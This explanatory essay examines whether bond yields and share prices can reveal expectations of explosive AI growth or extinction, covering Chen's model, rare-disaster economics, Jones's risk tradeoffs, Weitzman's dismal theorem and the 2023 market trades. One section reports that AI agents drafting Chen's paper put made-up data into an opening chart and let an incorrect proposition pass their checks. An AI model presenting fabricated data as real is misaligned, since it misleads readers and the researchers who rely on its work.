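Most of the price gap in Chen's table depends on the investor becoming poorer. If a singularity left the investor's consumption unchanged, the same calculation would make AI shares about 22 percent more expensive than other shares instead of twice as expensive. If the investor's consumption rose by 50 percent along with the economy's, the gap would be only 4 percent. Risk aversion matters less, since AI shares would still cost 1.8 times as much as other shares with a risk aversion of $\gamma = 2$.

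The explanation therefore works only if the people who set AI share prices expect AI to make them poorer. That is plausible for a programmer with a pension fund, but less so for someone who owns a large stake in the technology industry. The model can't be used to tell which kind of investor sets prices, because it assumes the same loss however many AI shares the investor buys.

Expected government policy also affects share prices. Chen considers a tax on the AI owners' consumption after a singularity, with the revenue paid to the household. In the main version of the model, a 20 percent tax would keep the household's consumption from falling, even if a tenth of the revenue were wasted. The gap between AI shares and other shares would then shrink to the 22 percent mentioned above. A high price for AI shares could therefore partly reflect doubts that governments will redistribute the gains.

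The evidence that investors buy AI shares for this reason is weak. The paper cites the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies and has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But the S&P 500 also contains the largest AI companies, and faster profit growth could explain much of the difference. The model also gives price-to-dividend ratios of 10 to 27, far too low to match the S&P 500's ratio of 94 in May.

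### A paper written mostly by AI

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of one appendix. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest from a page-and-a-half outline, with some agents revising the draft and others testing it. Chen chose the best of five drafts, stopped after 36 rounds with two tests still failing, and corrected a few errors by hand.

Chen acknowledges several mistakes. Early drafts had an opening chart with made-up data, which the testing agents flagged in the first and fourth rounds. The agents missed several relevant studies, including the one by Andrews and Farboodi. They also set consumption after extinction to zero, although leaving it undefined would be cleaner, since nobody is left to consume.

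The most serious error is in the paper's third proposition, that households unable to insure against displacement may want to block AI even when it would benefit society as a whole. Chen says this is incorrect as written, because the outline should have excluded extinction risk from that part, and that the testing agents didn't notice. The treatment of extinction there is odd because the paper gives extinction a utility of zero, but its formula gives every living person a negative utility, so dying out counts as an improvement.

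Another error seems to remain in the paper. In an extreme case with tenfold growth, the paper says that an extra dollar becomes 160,000 times as valuable to the household. But the household's consumption only halves in that case, so with $\gamma = 4$ the correct figure is 16. These errors don't affect the main table. Solving the model step by step for a 1 percent chance without extinction gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

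### Disasters that people survive

Payments in that future are so valuable because Chen's household survives but becomes poorer. Economists studied this kind of risk long before AI, to explain why American shares had earned so much more than safe bonds. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed in 1985 that a standard model could not produce such a large gap. Rietz (1988), in *The equity risk premium*, added a small chance of a severe crash to their model. Investors then demand a high return on shares, and if no crash comes, they earn that return without the losses. Mehra and Prescott rejected this solution in a 1988 reply with the same main title.

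Many economists thought that the crashes in Rietz's model had to be unrealistically large or frequent. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, therefore counted actual crashes. In 35 countries over 100 years, output per person fell by at least 15 percent 60 times, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. That is a chance of 1.7 percent per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent, and the largest was 64 percent, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

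Fear of such disasters raises the price of safe assets, which lowers the safe interest rate. Between 1929 and 1932, after inflation, American shares lost 16.5 percent a year while government bills gained 9.3 percent. Suppose that consumption and dividends fall as much as output in each of Barro's disasters, and that safe bonds always repay. With $\gamma = 2$, the risk of disasters then lowers the safe rate by about 2.3 percentage points and raises the equity premium by about 1 point. With $\gamma = 4$, it lowers the safe rate by about 11 points and raises the equity premium by nearly 6.

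The ten worst disasters, in which output fell by 45 percent or more, account for over half of the effect on the safe rate, even with $\gamma = 2$. But bonds can also lose value in disasters. German bills lost about 16 percent a year in real terms during the First World War, so Barro's model includes a chance of partial default.

Booms affect safe bonds much less than disasters of the same size. With $\gamma = 2$, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, while raising their consumption by half makes it 0.44 times as valuable. No boom can reduce the value of an extra dollar below zero, but a disaster can raise it without limit. Barro notes that adding equally likely booms to the model would leave its results much the same.

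The two kinds of risk can also offset each other in bond prices. Suppose investors see a 5 percent chance of a boom so large that a bond would be worthless to them, and a 5 percent chance that AI cuts their consumption by 29 percent, which doubles the value of a dollar when $\gamma$ is 2. The bond's value is then $0.90 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 2 = 1$, the same as if neither outcome were possible. A steady bond price can therefore be consistent with a 10 percent chance of an extreme outcome.

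### Why relative prices can't reveal extinction

In the bond equation that Andrews and Farboodi use, a payment is worth nothing both after human extinction and in complete abundance, so the best and worst outcomes affect asset prices in the same way.

Nor can investors detect either outcome by comparing two assets that pay on the same date. Suppose a safe payment due in 30 years is worth $50 today, and a claim on an AI company's dividend in the same year is worth $80. If investors now see a 10 percent chance of extinction before then, and the relative odds of all the other futures stay the same, the prices fall to $45 and $72. The dividend claim still costs 1.6 times as much as the safe payment. In symbols, let $M$ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar in a given future, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the two payments. Futures in which $M$ is zero drop out of both averages:

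$$\frac{E[MX]}{E[MY]} = \frac{E[MX \mid M > 0]}{E[MY \mid M > 0]}$$

This is consistent with Chen's table, even though AI shares lose some of their advantage there when singularities can cause extinction. They lose it mainly because survivable singularities become rarer. If there is a 1 percent chance of a singularity and a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the chance of a survivable one is 0.8 percent. AI shares then cost 1.7 times as much as other shares, the same ratio as with a 0.8 percent chance of a singularity and no extinction risk. The added 0.2 percent chance of extinction lowers both prices slightly but barely changes their ratio.

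This holds exactly only if abundance is complete. If people become ten times richer and $\gamma$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of its usual value. A share that paid a thousand times as much in that future would still be worth far more than a bond.

Comparing the prices of payments on different dates, such as those from bonds of different maturities, gives some information but can't isolate the risk of extinction. Greater impatience would change those prices in the same way as extinction risk, and expected growth can have a similar effect.

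### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Even if investors priced extinction correctly, the fall in asset prices would be a tiny part of what they stood to lose. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a standard estimate that reducing the risk of death is worth about $10 million per life saved, for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. By that measure, a 2 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to that person losing $200,000, but it lowers the value of a $100,000 portfolio by only $2,000. Share prices could therefore rise on news that made nearly everyone worse off, if it also raised expected profits in the futures where people survive.

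Jones's paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In its first model, AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ for each year that people use it, but each year also brings a probability $\delta$ of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

$$\delta\,v(c) < g$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6. With growth of 10 percent and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the risk costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and the growth is worth 10 percent, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and they should never start.

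As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, and at some point they should stop. Where that point lies depends on risk aversion. Jones writes utility as

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

and chooses the constant $\bar{u}$ so that life today is better than death by the right amount, which avoids the oddity in Chen's paper. When $\gamma$ is 1, the second term becomes $\ln c$, and economists call this log utility. The value of life then rises so slowly that, with a 1 percent yearly risk, people should keep using the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer if they survive, and they have a one in three chance of not surviving. With $\gamma = 2$, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk.

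The difference arises because utility has an upper limit when $\gamma$ is above 1. If today's consumption is 1 and $\gamma$ is 2, the utility of consuming $c$ is $7 - 1/c$. Utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

In Jones's second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Jones reports the results for 10 percent growth and for infinite consumption. The 30 percent column comes from the same formula.

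| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, the extinction risk that people should accept is almost the same for infinite consumption as for 10 percent growth. With log utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

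Unless utility is close to logarithmic, medical progress matters far more than extra consumption. The last column assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Longer lives don't have the diminishing returns that limit the value of wealth, so much larger risks become worth taking. Giving more weight to future generations strengthens this result. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with $\gamma = 2$ falls to about 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises to 91 percent if it does.

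These figures depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would disagree, and their cutoffs would be lower. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Jones says the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in the first model are made up.

### What if there is no limit to how bad things could get?

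In Jones's log case, an unlimited gain outweighs almost any risk, and unlimited losses can dominate a calculation in the same way. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, in which a tiny chance of ruin makes a safe future dollar almost infinitely valuable today.

The precaution term in the interest-rate equation assumes that consumption growth follows a bell curve and that people know its standard deviation. But they have to estimate it from limited data, and the true value could be much larger than their estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution. The two curves look almost the same in the middle, but the t distribution has fat tails, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

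As disasters get worse, they become less likely and an extra dollar becomes more valuable. Under a bell curve, the probability falls faster than the value rises, so the average value of a safe dollar is finite. Under the t distribution, the value rises faster, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but no amount of data makes the average finite.

Weitzman then puts a floor under consumption, which makes the average finite. He bases the floor on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation collapsing. If they value civilisation at 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when $\gamma$ is 2. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. An extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much as today at the first floor and a million times as much at the second. A one in 10,000 chance of hitting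 the floor would therefore add $1 to the value of a safe dollar in the first case and $100 in the second. Under the theorem, the value of a safe dollar rises without limit as the value placed on civilisation does.

Weitzman anticipated the objection that economists could simply cut off the worst outcomes. Doing so makes the infinite result finite, but the result then depends on where they make the cut, and they have little evidence for choosing one place over another. To avoid this problem, he argues, economists need good independent reasons to believe that the damage is limited.

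The main reply came from Nordhaus, who devised the tests for an approaching singularity. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) argues that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ chance of hitting the Earth. But real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be extremely expensive.

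The other assumption is that the tail is very fat. Nordhaus tested this using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, estimating how quickly larger falls become rarer. If the chance of consumption dropping below a fraction $c$ of its old level is proportional to $c^{k}$, a higher $k$ means a thinner tail. His estimates of $k$ are mostly around 4, but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Taking 3 as a typical value, he concludes that for the theorem to hold, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

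An error weakens this part of the reply. Nordhaus derives his condition for the probability density, whose exponent is $k - 1$, but then uses estimates of $k$ instead. With the correct exponent, the average value of a safe dollar becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches $k$. The threshold is therefore 3 instead of 4, or about 2.4 if the worst disasters are the best guide. Both values are within the range that economists use. However, the estimate for the worst disasters is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

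Nordhaus's asteroid objection doesn't depend on these estimates and is the stronger one. He also notes that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would make no difference to what people should do, however bad they were. He accepts that other dangers, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement", might fit the theorem better than climate change. For climate change, he can use 400,000 years of ice-core data to limit how much warming is plausible, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI.

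Even if Weitzman is right, the theorem is about a perfectly safe dollar, which investors can't buy. A disaster that destroyed 99 percent of consumption would probably leave the US Treasury unable to pay its debts. Government bonds would then not protect investors against it, so even a reasonable fear of such a disaster might not raise their price.

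## Can market prices be trusted as a forecast of explosive growth?

If bond investors have overlooked a coming boom, anyone who notices the mistake could make a lot of money. In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues estimated how much investors could lose on US government bonds alone. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price loses when interest rates rise by one point. Private investors owned about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a rise of three points would cost them 12 percent, or about $2 trillion. Even if rates rose only on bonds with more than ten years to run, the loss would be over $1 trillion.

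The main reason to trust market prices is that investors can profit by trading when they think prices are wrong. An investor who thinks long-term bonds are too expensive sells them, which lowers the price. Over time, money moves from investors who are often wrong to those who are often right, so a fairly small number of well-informed people can set the price. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it.

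An efficient price can still be a bad forecast. Chow and colleagues write that the current price is almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows in which direction. For example, investors who bought LTPZ, a fund of long-term TIPS, at its peak in November 2021 had lost 37 percent five years later, even with dividends reinvested, according to Total Real Returns (2026).

### Why a mistake could last

A bet on higher real rates may take decades to pay off. The bond fund LTPZ has a duration of about 20 years, so a rise of three percentage points in real rates would cut its price by about 60 percent. A trader could profit by short selling, which means borrowing shares to sell and buying them back later at a lower price. Spread over 20 years, a 60 percent gain is only 2.4 percent a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *AGI and the EMH* (2023), one investor reported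 that borrowing LTPZ shares cost between 4 and 6.4 percent a year.

Traders can also be right that yields will rise and still lose most of their money. The fund TTT aims to gain 3 percent on any day when long-term Treasuries lose 1 percent. It lost 94 percent between its launch in March 2012 and June 2026, according to MyPlanIQ's *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury* (2026), even though long-term yields were higher at the end of that period than at the start. Yields fell for years before they rose, and few investors or their clients would have waited for the rise.

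Winnings may also be useless after extinction or in great abundance. Chow and colleagues replied that this matters only if catastrophe comes overnight, before other investors can react. But a commenter on *AGI and the EMH* pointed out that it also matters if other investors react too late for the money to be useful. Suppose a bet gains $60 if AI transforms the economy and loses $10 otherwise. At a 20 percent chance of transformation, it makes $4 on average. If prices adjust in time in only half of those cases, and the trader loses $10 in the other half, the same bet loses $3 on average.

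Traders also have to be able to collect their winnings. A government could tax or seize them during an upheaval, or a broker could fail. Traders who expect AI to overturn political institutions have less reason to rely on contracts that those institutions enforce.

Believers can act by borrowing or saving less, without waiting for anyone else to change their mind. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5. But the benefit of adjusting can be tiny. A commenter imagined a woman who has $5 million to spend over 50 years and learns that the world has a 50 percent chance of ending in five years. If interest rates are zero, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 a year throughout. Assuming log utility, and that a life lived on $100 a year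 is worth nothing, the change raises her expected utility by only half a percent.

The case for trusting interest rates has a serious weakness, which is that people have little incentive to correct a mistake in them. If everyone shared her fear and acted on it, five-year real rates should rise by about 14 percentage points, but each person who ignores it loses almost nothing.

Prices also can't reflect the answer to a question that nobody with enough money has studied. One commenter doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Another spent nearly two months trying to bet on higher interest rates by selling futures that expired in December 2032, but found no buyer despite repeatedly lowering the asking price. According to a comment on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance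 of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By 2026, bond investors were openly discussing AI's effect on yields, but only in terms of slightly faster productivity growth. Yields would look the same whether investors had considered growth of 30 percent and dismissed it or had never thought about it.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

To judge whether a price is right, we need a model of what the right price would be. If the market price differs from the model's, either the investors or the model could be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this difficulty, known as the joint-hypothesis problem, in 1970.

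If long-term real yields fall by 0.1 percentage points when a company releases a better AI model, what that fall shows about investors' beliefs depends on which pricing model is correct.

| Pricing model | What the fall in yields would mean |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares in growth, $\gamma = 1$ | Expected growth fell by 0.1 points a year |
| Everyone shares in growth, $\gamma = 2$ | Expected growth fell by 0.05 points a year |
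| Growth expectations are unchanged and extinction risk moves yields | The yearly risk of extinction fell by 0.1 points |
| Owners of AI companies gain and bond buyers fear for their wages | Expected growth may have risen |

To tell which row is right, we need evidence beyond more data on yields, such as how yields have moved with growth forecasts in the past, or who buys bonds and whether they own AI shares.

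The problem also makes it easy for both sides to defend their views if yields stay low. Believers in explosive growth can say that investors have failed to see it coming, and sceptics can say that investors have considered the matter and disagree. Chow and colleagues conclude that testing the efficient-market hypothesis directly makes no sense, and that it is better to ask how quickly prices absorb new information.

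### How the trades of 2023 turned out

Chow and colleagues suggested that people who believed transformative AI was near could bet on higher real rates or borrow long-term at low ones. Others preferred AI shares. The table shows roughly how each approach would have done from the start of 2023 to November or early December 2026, with the last row for comparison.

| Trade | Result |
|---|---|
| Selling LTPZ short | 7% gain, before borrowing fees |
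| Buying TTT | 35% gain |
| Borrowing $100 for 30 years at the government's real rate | Debt now worth about $75 |
| Buying the Nasdaq-100 index | 146% gain, before dividends |
| Buying the S&P 500 | 90% gain, before dividends |

Selling LTPZ short at the start of 2023 would have earned about $4 a share by 18 November 2026, before borrowing fees. The price fell from about $59, as implied by dividend figures from MyPlanIQ, to $45.66, according to Stock Analysis' *PIMCO 15+ Year US TIPS Index Exchange-Traded Fund (LTPZ)* (2026), but a short seller also had to pay about $9.20 in dividends. A borrowing fee of 4 percent a year would have turned the profit into a loss, unless the broker paid interest on the cash from the sale. LTPZ returned 7 percent over the three years to late October 2026, according to ETF Central's *PIMCO 15+ Year U.S. TIPS Index ETF* (2026), so anyone who sold it short in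 the autumn of 2023 lost money even though AI improved enormously.

TTT rose from about $73 to $79.63, the price on 18 November in Stock Analysis' *ProShares UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury (TTT)* (2026), and paid about $19 in dividends. Monthly returns from PortfoliosLab's *UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury (TTT)* show that it gained 53 percent in the first ten months of 2023 and then lost 40 percent in the last two. Anyone who held it for the whole year lost 8 percent.

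The 2023 essay calculated that TTT would return 162 percent if rates rose by three points. Real rates have risen by about half that much, but TTT has returned less than a quarter of the 162 percent. One reason is that the fund resets its leverage every day, which loses money when prices fluctuate. If Treasuries gain 5 percent one day and return to their old price the next, TTT loses 15 percent and then gains 14.3 percent, leaving it down about 3 percent.

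Someone who borrowed $100 at a real rate of 1.6 percent, with everything due after 30 years, would owe $161 in 2023 dollars. With real rates now near 3 percent, that debt has a present value of about $75. Few people could borrow on such good terms, though. One commenter thought that 99 percent of people could do so only by refinancing a mortgage. The essay also suggested spending the money on AI safety work, whose value depends on what it achieved.

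A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* favoured buying shares in chipmakers, and noted that Nvidia had already risen by 161 percent in less than a year. Nvidia's value rose elevenfold, from about $360 billion at the end of 2022 to more than $4 trillion by October 2025, according to The Japan Times. The Nasdaq-100 is a more cautious bet on AI. It rose from 10,940 at the end of 2022 to 26,887 in early December 2026, after the November sell-off, according to prices shown with Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

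### What does a profit prove?

The profits from AI shares show that AI companies did better than investors in 2022 had expected. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96 billion, more than double its level a year earlier. A company can grow that fast without the whole economy doing so.

The profits from higher rates are even harder to interpret, because deficits, inflation and central banks could have raised rates without any change in beliefs about AI. Real rates rose by about two points during 2022, and in 2023 Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. Believers who accepted that explanation for 2022 can't treat the later rise as proof that they were right.

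A rise in real interest rates may still be weak evidence of explosive growth. Suppose someone gave explosive growth a 10 percent chance and thought real rates were one and a half times as likely to rise if it was coming as if it wasn't. Seeing rates rise should move their estimate to about 14 percent.

The bet on real rates pays off if other investors come to expect explosive growth, even if they are mistaken. A loss might only mean that they haven't changed their minds yet.

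### When markets were early or late

Chow and colleagues give two examples of markets responding very quickly to events. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have worked out which supplier was responsible before any definitive information was public. And when the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while shares in producers of other metals used in nuclear work hardly moved. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bombs contained lithium, a fact that was secret at the time.

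These stories are famous because investors guessed right, and one commenter on *AGI and the EMH* calls the Challenger case good storytelling rather than good evidence. In both cases, the event had already happened and investors had to work out which companies it affected, which is a different task from forecasting an unprecedented event decades ahead.

Covid-19 is a better test, because investors had to judge a coming catastrophe from early signs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned about the virus on 26 January 2020. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay remembers discussing on 6 February what to buy before a lockdown. American shares did not begin to crash until 20 February.

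Other commenters think the market responded to Covid reasonably well. By one count, 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each had ten or more new cases. In a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant put the chance of more than 10,000 deaths above 50 percent. Most of the public did not recognise the danger until around 12 March. Investors were perhaps two to four weeks behind the most alert amateurs and three weeks ahead of most of the public.

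Investors took a few weeks to react to the pandemic, and a delay that short would hardly matter for a 30-year bond. They might take much longer to recognise explosive growth, because they have no earlier example to learn from. Pandemics had happened many times before, and anyone could follow the case numbers daily. Investors can also react too early, as they did with the internet in 2000.

### AI company staff

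People at AI companies have an advantage over bond traders because they have used AI models that nobody outside can try yet. We can compare their forecasts with market prices using an economic model from the 2023 essay. It assumes that transformative AI has an 85 percent chance of bringing growth of 30 percent a year and a 15 percent chance of causing extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in 30-year real rates |
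|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rise since the start of 2023 is about 1.5 points. Even if AI caused all of it, and investors had previously given such AI no chance, under the model they would now put the chance of it arriving by 2043 at only about one in four. If the model is roughly right, investors seem to disagree strongly with anyone who expects such AI within a few years.

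Company leaders benefit from sounding optimistic, because high expectations help them raise money and sell products. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's model Astra had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable and versatile as a person. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Roytburg counted this as Huang's third such declaration.

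Staff may also generalise from their own work. AI is unusually good at programming, so people who build it see its effects sooner than people who run hospitals or building sites.

The company leaders with the boldest forecasts aren't typical of people who work on AI. In Karger and colleagues' survey, AI experts' median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 3 percent a year. Bond yields are much easier to reconcile with that forecast than with growth of 30 percent.

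Knowledge inside AI companies may also be slow to reach the bond market. An employee who expects a boom probably already owns shares in the company, which would gain far more from a boom than a bet against Treasuries would. Even well-informed employees with a lot of money at stake may therefore never trade bonds.

### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus avoid the joint-hypothesis problem because users state probabilities directly. Users also have less reason to flatter the industry. But Chow and colleagues warn against treating these sites like financial markets, since nobody can make a fortune by correcting a bad forecast. Forecasters, like traders, also gain nothing from correctly predicting extinction.

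Forecasting questions about AI are usually much narrower than "will growth be explosive?" Since late 2023, forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 percent. If they meant a 95 percent chance of limitless wealth or extinction within 30 years, and bond investors agreed, the 30-year real yield should be about 10 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. The actual yield is only about 3 percent. Investors may disagree with the forecasters, but both could be right if AI passes the tests in the Metaculus question and growth stays ordinary.

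Chow and colleagues propose markets in long-run GDP, for instance through bonds whose payments rise with GDP. Investors would then be betting real money on a precise question, but the joint-hypothesis problem would return. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that explosive growth will make the economy, and their own consumption, ten times as large as it would otherwise be when the bonds fall due. If $\gamma$ is 1, the GDP-linked bond should cost 22 percent more than an inflation-protected bond that pays the same without explosive growth. If $\gamma$ is 2, it should cost only 2 percent more, because the extra payment would arrive when investors are so rich that they value additional money very little.
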